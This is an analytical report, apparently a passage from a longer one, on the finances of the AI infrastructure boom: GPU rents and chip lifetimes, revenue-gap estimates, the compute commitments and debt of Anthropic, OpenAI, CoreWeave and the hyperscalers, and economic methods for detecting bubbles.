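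At first, rents supported his view. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports that one index of H100 rents fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. Rents then recovered. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that the hourly price in one-year contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers were renewing contracts at the rates agreed two or three years earlier, and some had extended them to 2028, when the oldest H100s will be more than five years old. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market and helps arrange rentals, so it has some interest in the market being active, but the renewals would be hard to explain if the chips were nearly worthless.

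Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks the hourly rental prices that cloud companies advertise. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for chips released from 2020 to 2023, including the H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of chips on offer changes from month to month, so neither median tracks the price of a single product.

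Even $1.06 is far more than the cost of electricity. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, uses about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs 11 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner would therefore seldom switch off a working chip to save power. An owner with a limited power supply might replace it, though, if a newer chip could earn more from the same electricity.

These rents make a five-year life more plausible than a three-year one, at least for chips bought in 2022 and 2023. They are weaker evidence about chips bought in 2026. Lee and Greenbaum think current rents fit a life of five to six years or more, but warn that the rents may only reflect a shortage. SemiAnalysis describes such a shortage, caused partly by higher memory prices, which made some operators delay or abandon new servers. Resale prices would be better evidence, because the buyer of a used chip pays for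 all the years it has left, but few such sales become public.

### Why the analysts' estimates differ

Cahn got $600 billion by doubling Nvidia's run-rate revenue, because chips were about half the cost of a data centre, and then doubling the result to leave the business using the chips a 50% gross margin. By July 2026 the same method gave $1.5 trillion. Cahn explains that final customers must pay this amount over the whole life of one year's equipment. Spread over five years, it is $300 billion a year, close to the $325 billion above.

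In 2024 he had compared the $600 billion with AI companies' revenue for a single year and found a gap of $500 billion. That comparison makes sense only if the companies keep spending at the same rate. They would then be using equipment from five years of purchases at once, and since each year's purchases must earn a fifth of $600 billion a year, all five together must earn $600 billion a year.

JPMorgan calculated in November 2025 that AI needed $650 billion in yearly revenue to return 10% on investment, equivalent to about $35 a month from every iPhone user. Tom's Hardware's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend* says this covers all investment expected through 2030 and that the revenue must continue indefinitely. If that investment is about $5 trillion, an estimate circulating at the time, a 10% return would take about $500 billion a year, leaving only about $150 billion for electricity, staff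 and new chips. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *How is AI being monetized?* applies the same $650 billion to "current AI investments", a much smaller amount, which would make the calculation more realistic.

*How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), by the consultancy Bain, uses the usual ratio between capital spending and revenue at cloud companies to conclude that spending $500 billion a year requires $2 trillion of yearly revenue. This is more than the $1.1 trillion that the payback formula gives once five years of purchases overlap, because a cloud company's revenue also has to pay for engineers, sales staff and taxes. Bain estimates that revenue would still fall $800 billion short if businesses moved all the computing they run themselves to the cloud and also reinvested the savings from using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research.

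Goldman Sachs' best-known figures are estimates of investment rather than revenue. Lee and Greenbaum project that yearly AI investment will rise from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, for a total of $7.6 trillion. They started from Wall Street forecasts of Nvidia's sales, assumed these were 75% of all spending on computing, and added the cost of the buildings and power the chips would need. Their projection therefore isn't evidence that customers will want the capacity.

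| Estimate | Spending covered | Revenue needed | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cahn, June 2024 | One year at the 2024 rate | $600 billion over the equipment's life | Chips are half the cost, and their user has a 50% margin |
| JPMorgan, November 2025 | Investment through 2030 | $650 billion a year for ever | A 10% return |
| Bain, 2025 | $500 billion every year | $2 trillion a year | Cloud companies' usual ratio of spending to revenue |
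| Lee and Greenbaum, May 2026 | $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031 | None given | Forecasts of Nvidia's sales |
| Cahn, July 2026 | One year, about $750 billion | $1.5 trillion over the equipment's life | As in 2024 |
| Goldman Sachs strategists, September 2026 | The five largest American hyperscalers | About $300 billion a year | The companies break even |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because some figures cover one year's equipment while others cover equipment bought every year, or because some count lifetime revenue while others count annual revenue. But Bain's $2 trillion figure and Goldman Sachs' $300 billion figure also reflect a real disagreement about how many other costs AI revenue must cover.

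### Compared with software, advertising and wages

The $590 billion that final customers might pay for 2026's equipment is about half of what the world spends on advertising in a year, which is a little over $1 trillion. It is also between two-fifths and all of what the world spends on software, depending on the estimate. Goldman Sachs puts software at less than 0.5% of world output, or around $600 billion a year, according to Axios' *Goldman bankers say the next AI boom is in the physical economy* (2026). The research firm Gartner counts more broadly and forecast about $1.4 trillion for 2026.

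This is a lot of new spending, but it doesn't require machines that can replace people. Spread over 300 million employees, it comes to about $2,000 each. J.P. Morgan Asset Management reports that large firms already spend $1,000 to $3,500 per employee on software.

Wages are a much larger pool. American office workers, from managers to clerks, earn roughly $4 trillion to $5 trillion a year, judging by the government's 2024 wage survey. Worldwide, office workers might earn about $20 trillion. This is a guess that assumes they get a third of what all workers receive, which is about half of world output, or some $60 trillion.

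The table uses that guess to estimate how much more productive AI would have to make the average office worker. Like the earlier estimate for Anthropic, it assumes that employers spend a third of the gain on the AI and that the developer spends 55% of its revenue on computing. The last row uses the $6.8 trillion that Lee and Greenbaum project for 2027 to 2031. The lower figures in that row assume that 40% of the money goes into buildings and power equipment that last 20 years.

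| Spending to recover | Needed by data-centre owners each year | Paid by final customers each year | Productivity gain needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of 2026 | $325 billion | $590 billion | 9% |
| AI part of 2024 to 2027 | $790 billion | $1.4 trillion | 22% |
| Projected AI investment, 2027 to 2031 | $2.3 trillion to $3.0 trillion | $4.3 trillion to $5.5 trillion | 64% to 82% |

Neither the 9% gain in the first row nor the 22% gain in the second requires human-level AI. The 9% is less than the 15% that customer-support agents gained in the 2025 study, though every office worker in the world would have to gain that 9%. The 22% would require better AI, or people who had learned to use it better.

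The third row comes much closer. Wages will probably be about a third higher by 2032, which would lower the required gain to between 50% and 60%. Some revenue will also come from advertising, entertainment and factories rather than office work. Even so, AI that made the average office worker 50% more productive would be doing a large part of the job. The strong reading is therefore hard to defend for the money already spent, but fairly plausible for what companies may spend by 2031. Cahn's original claim was about plans of this kind for the next ten years. Companies can still cancel a plan if the revenue does not appear, as Zuckerberg has said Meta could.

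### Other uses for the computers

A data centre can earn rent from anyone who needs its computers. If OpenAI stopped paying, the owner could rent them to Anthropic, to a company running an open model or to scientists designing drugs. If models stopped improving, chips that had been training new ones could run existing models for customers instead. The land, the building and the connection to the power grid would outlast the chips. Jassy also says that customers who spend more on AI buy more of Amazon's ordinary computing and storage, so some of the data-centre spending supports an older business.

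A share in a model developer has no such second use, because it is a claim on one company's profits. If a rival overtakes that company, its computing contracts could even become a burden.

The owner's advantage is greatest when one tenant fails and others are waiting. It is much smaller when demand for AI computing falls everywhere, because every owner then looks for new tenants at once. AI chips are also poorly suited to most websites and databases, which run on cheaper processors. Sequoia Capital's 2024 essay compares data centres with airlines. Because airlines' costs are mostly fixed, competition tends to push prices down until they barely cover running costs. In the example of 2026's spending, the owners need $325 billion a year in rent, of which $130 billion covers running costs. If rents halved and running costs stayed the same, the owners would keep about $33 billion a year. After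 five years they would have recovered $163 billion of their $740 billion, even with every computer still in use.

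## How debt and fixed contracts would spread a disappointment

Data-centre owners protect themselves against falling rents by signing tenants to long contracts. That moves much of the risk to model developers, whose own customers can leave at short notice. If AI sales disappoint, developers could owe more each year than they take in. How far the damage would spread depends on how much cash the developers hold, who has lent to their suppliers and who has guaranteed the loans.

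### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic has large long-term obligations to its suppliers but few long-term commitments from its customers. By 10 November 2026 its purchase and lease commitments had reached $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is more than 80 times the $10.8 billion of future purchases its customers had committed to as of June.

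Many of the commitments are take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, or about $11 billion a year on average. If that minimum applied evenly and Anthropic used only $8 billion of computing in a year, it would still owe Amazon the other $3 billion. Anthropic can leave only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. Its contract with Microsoft is slightly looser, since Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Its contract with SpaceX is much looser, because either side can leave on 90 days' notice, although the price is set at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 (SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison 2026).

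News reports have given at least four totals for Anthropic's commitments, largely because they count different things.

| Total | Where it comes from | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $475 billion | October prospectus | Cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and smaller companies, but no leased chips |
| $518 billion | Confidential draft, reported in September | $252.5 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, $161.2 billion of Broadcom chip leases, up to $84.5 billion with xAI and about $20 billion with AMD |
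| About $750 billion | October prospectus | The $475 billion plus up to $275 billion of leased chips |
| $895 billion | Amendment of 2 November | Purchases and leases of computing and supporting infrastructure |

The figures for the draft come from KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report, and those for the October prospectus come from Kahn. New cloud contracts can't explain much of the jump from $750 billion to $895 billion within a week, because the minimums owed to Amazon, Google and Microsoft rose by only about $7 billion, from $269 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*) to $276.2 billion. The larger total probably counts more kinds of commitment. It runs to 2045, long after today's chips will have worn out, which suggests that it includes long leases on buildings.

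Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, notes that the $895 billion excludes further Google chips for 2028 to 2031, estimated to cost $125 billion to $150 billion.

The payment dates matter more than the total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than its current annualized revenue of about $68 billion. It expects to incur $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030, which works out to about $117 billion a year after the first year. In the third quarter of 2026, computing cost 58% of its revenue. To keep that share steady, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $200 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030, about three times what it earns now. At the $6,000 per employee used earlier, that corresponds to about 34 million well-paid employees. Revenue on that scale does not require human-level AI, but Anthropic would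 need it by the time the payments are due.

So far, fixed bills have helped Anthropic. Its computing costs fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue a year later. Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that revenue outgrew the capacity the company had already ordered. But if revenue fell by a fifth and the bills stayed the same, computing would take 73 cents of each dollar of revenue instead of 58.

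Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that a developer that orders too little computing power loses customers to rivals, while one that orders too much may be unable to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans around a growth rate that he sees about a 90% chance of beating. That is a sensible rule, but it depends on how well he can judge the odds in a market only a few years old.

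### What OpenAI has promised to pay

In November 2025 Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, a figure that critics still repeat. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts about half that in signed contracts, $730.4 billion, including about $300 billion for Oracle and $250 billion for Microsoft. OpenAI has promised Amazon about $138 billion, the amount left after subtracting Anthropic's contract from Amazon's total.

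On the same count, Anthropic has signed contracts worth $671.5 billion. OpenAI has promised nearly $15 for each dollar of its run-rate revenue, and Anthropic about $10. Anthropic cannot cancel $441.7 billion of its contracts except in special cases such as a supplier's breach. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is less tightly bound than Anthropic.

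### Following a dollar around the circle

Suppliers have helped to pay for some of these orders. AMD, which makes chips, has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply it with computing capacity worth more than $20 billion. Suppose AMD pays a dollar for Anthropic shares, and Anthropic spends that dollar on a chip from AMD that cost 50 cents to make. AMD reports a dollar of sales and 50 cents of gross profit, but it has 50 cents less cash and holds the shares instead. If Anthropic's customers pay enough to use the chip, the shares should keep their value and the profit will have been real, but otherwise AMD will have given the chip away.

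Vendor finance, in which a seller helps the buyer to pay, is common and doesn't by itself mean that demand is weak. Carmakers, for example, lend to people who buy their cars. It overstates demand when the buyer would have ordered less without the seller's money and can't earn enough from its own customers to pay for the order. AMD's investment in Anthropic would cover at most a quarter of Anthropic's purchases from AMD, so Anthropic must find most of the money elsewhere. Some of that money may come from another supplier, and circular financing can involve several companies. *When the music stops* (Johnsson, 2026) gives an example in which Nvidia invests in both CoreWeave and OpenAI, and CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips and rents them to OpenAI.

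Under a March 2026 agreement, Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate, a dollar of rent would grow to a debt of $1.56 in five years. Anthropic had only $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*), so it probably could not have ordered as many chips without such financing. Its revenue then grew so fast that the orders now look justified, but Broadcom could not have known that in March.

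Circular deals also tie suppliers' profits to their customers' valuations. Amazon recorded a gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic investment in the first quarter of 2026. If Anthropic got into trouble, Amazon would have to report losses on that investment just as Anthropic, one of its largest customers, was spending less.

Outsiders would struggle to trace these financial ties. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 ties between the companies, only four of which appear by name in both sides' documents. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a company its prospectus does not mention. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes also differ by $15.7 billion.

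In August 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared profit margins across the AI supply chain. Rogelberg (2026), in *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn't make sense*, reports that makers of chips and equipment kept 41 cents of each dollar of sales, while companies selling models and applications lost 59 cents. Slok concluded that the suppliers' profits come from "investors" rather than being "earned from customers". This described Anthropic fairly well in 2025, when it lost more than $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion. It is much less true now, since Anthropic's operating loss was only about 4% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Slok's conclusion probably still fits many smaller companies, and it may fit OpenAI, which has published no full accounts.

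### The turn to borrowing

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure. According to Ehsan, the combined free cash flow of the five biggest technology companies had turned negative by October. A company with negative free cash flow must use its savings, sell shares or borrow.

The five largest hyperscalers, including Oracle, sold $121 billion of bonds in 2025. Bank of America calculated that this was four times their yearly average over the previous five years. They borrowed faster in 2026. In February alone, Oracle sold $25 billion of bonds and Alphabet sold about $32 billion, including a 100-year bond.

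Companies also build data centres through separate legal entities, which keeps the debt off their own balance sheets. In October 2025 Meta set one up for a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of it and Meta owns 20%. Meta rents the building and can leave after four years, but it has guaranteed the investors part of the building's value if it does, so leaving could cost it billions of dollars.

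Much of the money comes from private credit, which means loans from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that one vehicle that leases chips to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, and that Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* names Apollo and Blackstone as the firms arranging the loan, so Apollo, Slok's employer, has a large financial stake in the developers whose losses he worries about. Private loans are rarely traded, so pension funds and insurers that have invested in them may not learn that a loan has gone bad until the borrower stops paying.

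The Federal Reserve's November 2026 financial stability report put these hidden commitments at more than $3 trillion for a group of large technology companies, according to *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (Zitron, 2026). About $1 trillion is rent on leases that have not begun, and about $2 trillion is take-or-pay contracts and guarantees like Meta's.

### Why CoreWeave's debt has two prices

CoreWeave had $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June. Borrowing linked to the company shows how much interest rates depend on what secures a loan. In June, Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7% by selling bonds for a data centre it leases to CoreWeave (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). The bondholders have a claim on the building and the rent.

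CoreWeave's customer-backed loans work the same way. A subsidiary holds the chips and a contract with a customer such as Meta, and the customer's payments go to the lenders before CoreWeave receives anything. The lenders therefore rely mainly on the customer for repayment. People who own CoreWeave's unsecured bonds have no claim on particular chips or contracts, and get only what remains after the other lenders are paid.

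In the same month, CoreWeave sold unsecured bonds at a yield of 9.675%, so the lack of security added less than three percentage points to its borrowing cost. The rest of the gap opened later. Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) quotes a Reuters report of 16 October that CoreWeave's bonds had fallen to distressed levels. The yield that week was about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), and by 6 November it had passed 16%. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave's High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026) puts the average yield for risky companies at 8.41% in mid-October.

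CoreWeave still pays the original 9.625% a year on these bonds, but a new buyer can get a bond that promises $100 in 2032 for about $77, which raises the yield to 16%. If bondholders recovered 40 cents on the dollar after a default, the extra yield over a safe 5% would compensate them for a default risk of about 18% a year. Investors probably think the risk is lower than that, because they also want a reward for bearing it. But CoreWeave would have to pay something like 16% to borrow more on the same terms, and few data centres earn that much.

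These prices aren't clear evidence that demand for AI is weakening. *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026) summarises a CNBC report that links the rise to new political obstacles to building data centres. Such obstacles are bad for a company that has borrowed to expand, but they could raise the rents of data centres already running.

### If revenue growth halved

Suppose Anthropic's lenders and shareholders expect its sales to grow by 20% a quarter over the year to September 2027, but sales grow by only 10% a quarter. The table assumes costs other than computing stay at their third-quarter level, excluding the non-cash charge for donations.

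| Year to September 2027 | Growth of 20% a quarter | Growth of 10% a quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $110 billion | $87 billion |
| Commitments due | −$71 billion | −$71 billion |
| Other costs | −$23 billion | −$23 billion |
| Left over | $16 billion | −$7 billion |

Anthropic could easily cover that shortfall. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and has since raised about $119.5 billion. If its sales then stopped growing, it would fall about $40 billion short each year, and its savings would last beyond 2030. If a price war cut its revenue to $50 billion a year, its savings would run out around the middle of 2030. These estimates assume that Anthropic cancels nothing, but it could leave the SpaceX contract within 90 days and save $15 billion a year. SpaceX would then lose that revenue even though no one had missed a payment.

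OpenAI has less room to absorb a disappointment. Its contract with Oracle alone averages about $60 billion a year over roughly five years from 2027, more than the $50 billion a year that OpenAI now takes in. It was counting on much faster growth and on new investors, and it has already had to cut the target of its latest funding round. If growth halved, OpenAI would probably ask its suppliers for more time before it missed a payment, and they might agree because they would earn nothing from an empty data centre.

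A data-centre company that depends on OpenAI or a similar tenant would therefore be more likely to miss a debt payment first. CoreWeave is one candidate. Oracle is larger and has an old, profitable software business, but Rogelberg reports that it spent $23.7 billion more than it brought in during its last financial year. It also has nearly $130 billion of debt and $260 billion of leases on data-centre projects that have not begun. It would owe rent on those data centres whether or not OpenAI paid to use them.

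When a data-centre company fails, its shareholders lose first, then the owners of its unsecured bonds, and then lenders with a claim on the chips and buildings. That claim protects them less than it seems to, since they would all be selling chips at the same time. Guarantees can also pass losses back to suppliers. If Anthropic stopped paying for the chips it leases through the $35 billion vehicle, Broadcom would have to pay the lenders while its own orders were falling.

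Orders for new chips would fall even while people used AI more. A cloud company that bought 50 machines last year and now has 150 would order 75 more if it expected demand to grow by 50%. If demand grew by only 25%, it would need about 38, about a quarter fewer than it bought last year, even though its business was still growing. Nvidia has commitments of its own, about $272 billion up to January 2028 by Zitron's reading of its accounts, so it could not cut its costs as quickly as customers cut their orders.

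Because share prices depend on growth many years ahead, they could fall much further than orders. Damodaran's case for valuing Anthropic at $2 trillion requires revenue to grow by 37% a year for ten years. At half that rate, revenue would reach about $270 billion instead of $1.2 trillion, and the same method would give a value of less than $500 billion. The fall would be smaller if investors treated a bad year as temporary. But a low share price makes it harder for a developer to raise the money it needs to pay its suppliers.

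A disappointment would also reduce households' savings. In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, until that summer the second most senior official at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated that a crash as large as the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors another $15 trillion. She thought it could cut growth in American consumer spending by 3.5 percentage points. Companies that had not invested in AI would then lose customers too.

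### What the financial authorities think

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, described much the same chain of events in its June 2026 annual report. It said hyperscalers had begun to borrow because their spending had outpaced their earnings. Disappointing returns could "turn the capex boom into a protracted investment bust", it said, and if hyperscalers cut back, many of their suppliers would struggle to repay their debts.

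The Bank of England raised this worry in December 2025, citing industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. A fall in AI share prices would therefore hurt lenders more than it would have a few years earlier. The European Central Bank warned in November 2025 that high share prices, concentrated in a few companies, could fall sharply. It was most concerned about investment funds that might have to sell quickly to repay their own investors or lenders.

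In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI shares, together with tighter credit, would take 0.4 percentage points off world growth that year, or roughly $500 billion of output. Gopinath's estimated losses are much larger, mainly because she assumed a far bigger crash. The three European and IMF assessments were made before most of 2026's borrowing, which has made lenders more vulnerable, and before most of Anthropic's growth, which has made one large borrower safer.

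### Collapse or a loss that profits can absorb

Ed Zitron, a technology writer and persistent critic of the industry, expects much worse. He adds the $3 trillion of promises in the Federal Reserve's report to Anthropic's $895 billion and OpenAI's $718 billion, for a total of more than $4.6 trillion. He thinks these obligations could fail at unknown times. He also argues that the hyperscalers' AI revenue depends on two customers. OpenAI provided about $24 billion of Microsoft's $34 billion of AI revenue in its last financial year, and about 11% of all Microsoft's revenue in the latest quarter.

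The $4.6 trillion overstates the possible losses. When Anthropic pays Google for computing, Google can use the money to pay its own suppliers, so adding the two promises together counts much of the same money twice. A company that leases a data centre also gets to use it, so it loses only the difference between the rent and what the space is worth. Zitron is right, though, about the two customers, and also that outsiders rarely know which contracts a company can cancel or when its payments fall due.

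On the other side, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic still has most of the $141 billion it had raised by the time of its prospectus, and Johnsson thinks the largest technology companies could absorb a fall in valuations. The numbers support them. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft earned more than $350 billion after tax in 2025. By the rule used earlier, about $950 billion of their spending from 2024 to 2026 is for AI. If half of that proved worthless, they would lose less than a year and a half of profits, and they have already paid for most of the equipment. Their future commitments are harder to absorb, since Alphabet alone has $213 billion of purchase commitments due within twelve months.

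The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the hyperscalers' best defence is to stop building. They could then use most of the roughly $740 billion a year they now spend to pay their debts. But that money is also the income of chip makers, builders and data-centre companies, many of which have borrowed expecting to receive it. Zitron himself considers a halt in hyperscaler spending more dangerous than OpenAI's failure to pay Oracle. Microsoft and Alphabet could survive a disappointment with lower profits and spare computers, while CoreWeave's bondholders lost most of their money.

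## Whether a bubble can be recognised before it bursts

Anyone who knew that AI investments were overpriced before their prices fell could avoid the losses. Economists can identify price rises that often end in a crash, but they can't reliably predict when the crash will come. Most of their methods also need a long history of market prices, which the leading model developers don't have.

### Why a bubble has to grow

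A share's fundamental value, F, is what its expected future cash is worth today. If the price P is higher, the difference B is the bubble:

P = F + B

F includes cash that would arrive only with human-level AI, weighted by the probability of getting it. On this definition, a bubble requires buyers who pay more than they think the cash is worth because they hope to resell at a higher price. An investor who pays a high price because she expects human-level AI may be making a bad forecast, but she isn't taking part in a bubble.

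Such buyers will hold only a bubble that they expect to grow. If investors want a yearly return r, today's price must equal next year's expected price plus dividend, divided by 1 + r. The same is true of fundamental value alone. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the dividend and leaves

E[B next year] = (1 + r) × B,

where E means the average over everything that might happen. The bubble pays no dividend, so its growth has to supply the whole return.

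A bubble that may burst must grow faster than the return investors require for as long as it lasts. With a required return of 10% and a 20% chance of bursting each year, it has to grow by 1.10/0.80 − 1, or 37.5%, in every year that it doesn't burst. Suppose a share costs $120, of which $100 is fundamental value growing by 3% a year and $20 is a bubble. If the bubble lasts five years, it grows to $98, and its part of the price rises from 17% to 46%. The price rises by 9% in the first year and 16% in the fifth, and economists can look for that acceleration.

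Wang and Chen also describe theories in which optimists set a share's price because pessimists cannot easily bet against it. The price could then stay too high for years without accelerating, and a search for acceleration would not detect the overpricing.

### Fama's objection

The economist Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel prize for his work on asset prices, doubts that anyone can identify a bubble. To show that a price is too high, an economist needs a model of the right price, including a forecast of cash flows and a discount rate. When the actual price differs from the model's, either could be wrong. Wang and Chen accept that their own approach has this problem too.

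Anthropic's shares show how hard it is to recognise a bubble. On 3 December they were valued at $700 billion more than Damodaran estimated they were worth. That gap might be a bubble, but lowering his discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points would raise his estimate enough to close it.

Fama defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". Under that definition, an economist can test for bubbles without a model of value by checking whether steep price rises are regularly followed by falls. Pointing to a past boom and crash isn't enough.

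### How prices could rise and fall without a mistake

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) presents a model in which a new industry's shares rise and then fall even though every investor is rational. At first nobody knows how productive the new technology is. A few companies try it on a small scale, and the rest of the economy adopts it only if the results are good enough.

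While the industry is small, its failure would barely affect most people's wealth. Investors can spread the risk by owning other shares, so they accept a modest return and pay a high price. Good results raise expected profits, and share prices climb. But they also make it more likely that the whole economy will come to depend on the technology. A disappointment would then hurt nearly every company at once, and owning other shares would offer little protection. Investors therefore demand a higher return, which lowers the price they will pay. Late in the process, this can outweigh the higher expected profits and cause share prices to fall.

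For example, a share that will pay $5 next year and 3% more each year after that is worth $100 to investors who want a return of 8%. If good news raises the first payment to $6 but also leads investors to want a return of 11%, the share is worth $75.

Investors in Pástor and Veronesi's model never expect the fall in share prices, and on average they earn a fair return. The rise and fall stands out in hindsight because historians look at the technologies that succeeded. Pástor and Veronesi found evidence for their account in the internet boom. Between 1997 and 2002, the volatility of the technology-heavy Nasdaq index (the size of its typical swings) tripled, while volatility on older American exchanges doubled. They found a similar pattern in railway shares before 1857.

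Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with its original code and found that prices collapse only in a simplified version, in which the economy must either adopt the technology or give it up for good on one preset date. Shortly before that date, a little good news can change the expected decision from giving up the technology to adopting it, so the risk jumps. If the economy can adopt at any time, the risk builds gradually and prices keep rising.

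Pástor and Veronesi thought that both versions gave similar results, but for the more realistic one they published only the ratio of price to book value (the capital on a company's books). That ratio falls, but book value grows faster than the ratio declines, so the price still rises. Gutierrez and Ready tried 16 combinations of the main assumptions and found no price collapse when the date was not fixed, though more extreme assumptions can produce one.

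In the dot-com crash, profits and profit forecasts fell together with share prices, whereas under the theory prices should have started to fall while profits were still improving. Gutierrez and Ready also found that the share prices and profitability of companies owned by five AI funds rose together from October 2022 to December 2025.

The fall in AI shares in November 2026 fits the theory more closely, since Cahn saw prices dropping while the technology was stronger than ever. But the theory requires profits to improve, and better models do not guarantee that. Anthropic had just reported slower growth, and OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. Investors' disappointment with these results is a simpler explanation for the fall than fear that AI had become too important.

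### What followed earlier booms

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, took up Fama's challenge by starting from booms instead of crashes. They searched American share prices from 1926 to 2014 for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude recoveries from earlier falls, they also required a rise of at least 50% over five years. They found 40 such episodes and counted a crash whenever prices fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years.

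Twenty-one of the 40 industries crashed. Two years after first qualifying as booms, these 21 had lost 42% on average, while the other 19 had gained 46%. The average return across all 40 was about zero, as was the market's over the same periods. Fama was right that a steep rise does not by itself predict unusually poor returns.

It does predict a higher risk of a crash. The table shows how often a crash followed, in the United States and in a second sample of foreign industries from 1987 to 2012.

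| Rise over two years | American episodes | Share that crashed | Foreign episodes | Share that crashed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| At least 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| At least 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| At least 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| At least 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

Over the whole period, an American industry picked at random had a 14% chance of crashing within two years. The 80% in the last row is much higher, but it comes from 12 crashes in only 15 episodes. Even if those episodes were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 96%. They were not fully independent, because one boom can lift several industries. For example, software, computer hardware and electronic equipment appear separately in the list of 40, although all three belonged to the dot-com boom.

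Greenwood and colleagues then compared the booms that crashed with those that did not. Before a crash, volatility had usually risen, and young companies had gained more than old ones. In the booms that crashed, 34% of companies had issued new shares, compared with 22% in the others. The whole stock market was also more expensive in the booms that crashed, and more of the industry's rise had come in the second of the two years.

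Neither heavy trading nor sales growth distinguished the industries that crashed from those that did not. This weakens the argument that AI companies' growing revenue is evidence against a crash, because the industries that crashed had also been growing fast.

The comparison covers 11 features, so one or two might look useful by chance. Under the strictest correction for this, no feature passes in the American data, though price acceleration comes very close. In the foreign data, four pass, including price acceleration.

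Acting on a correct warning can be expensive. In the 21 American booms that crashed, prices rose by another 30% on average and peaked about six months after first qualifying as booms. Software shares qualified in March 1999 and gained 59% more over the next 11 months. An investor who bet against them that March might have run out of money before the crash.

These odds apply to whole industries with at least ten listed companies. Nvidia's shares rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, far more than 150%, but a single company's shares swing more than an industry's, so the 80% is weak evidence about Nvidia.

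### Testing for explosive prices

Greenwood and colleagues measured how far prices had risen. Another group of economists tests whether the rise is feeding on itself, as a growing bubble should. In Phillips, Wu and Yu (2007), *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq*, the basic tool is a regression that predicts each price from the one before:

x_t = μ + δx_(t−1) + recent changes in x + error

Here x_t is the logarithm of the price at time t, and μ is a constant. If the coefficient δ (delta) is below 1, the price tends to drift back to its average after a rise. If δ is exactly 1, the price wanders at random, roughly as ordinary share prices do. If δ is above 1, the price moves away from its starting level faster and faster, which economists call explosive behaviour.

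Any estimate of δ contains some error, so the test subtracts 1 from the estimate and divides the result by the standard error, which is the typical size of that error. The price counts as explosive if this ratio exceeds a threshold that a randomly wandering price would rarely reach.

This test can miss a bubble that has already burst, because the crash looks like a return to normal. Phillips and his co-authors therefore run the regression repeatedly, first on a short stretch of early prices and then again after adding each later price. They date the bubble's start to when the result first rises above the threshold, and its end to when the result falls back below.

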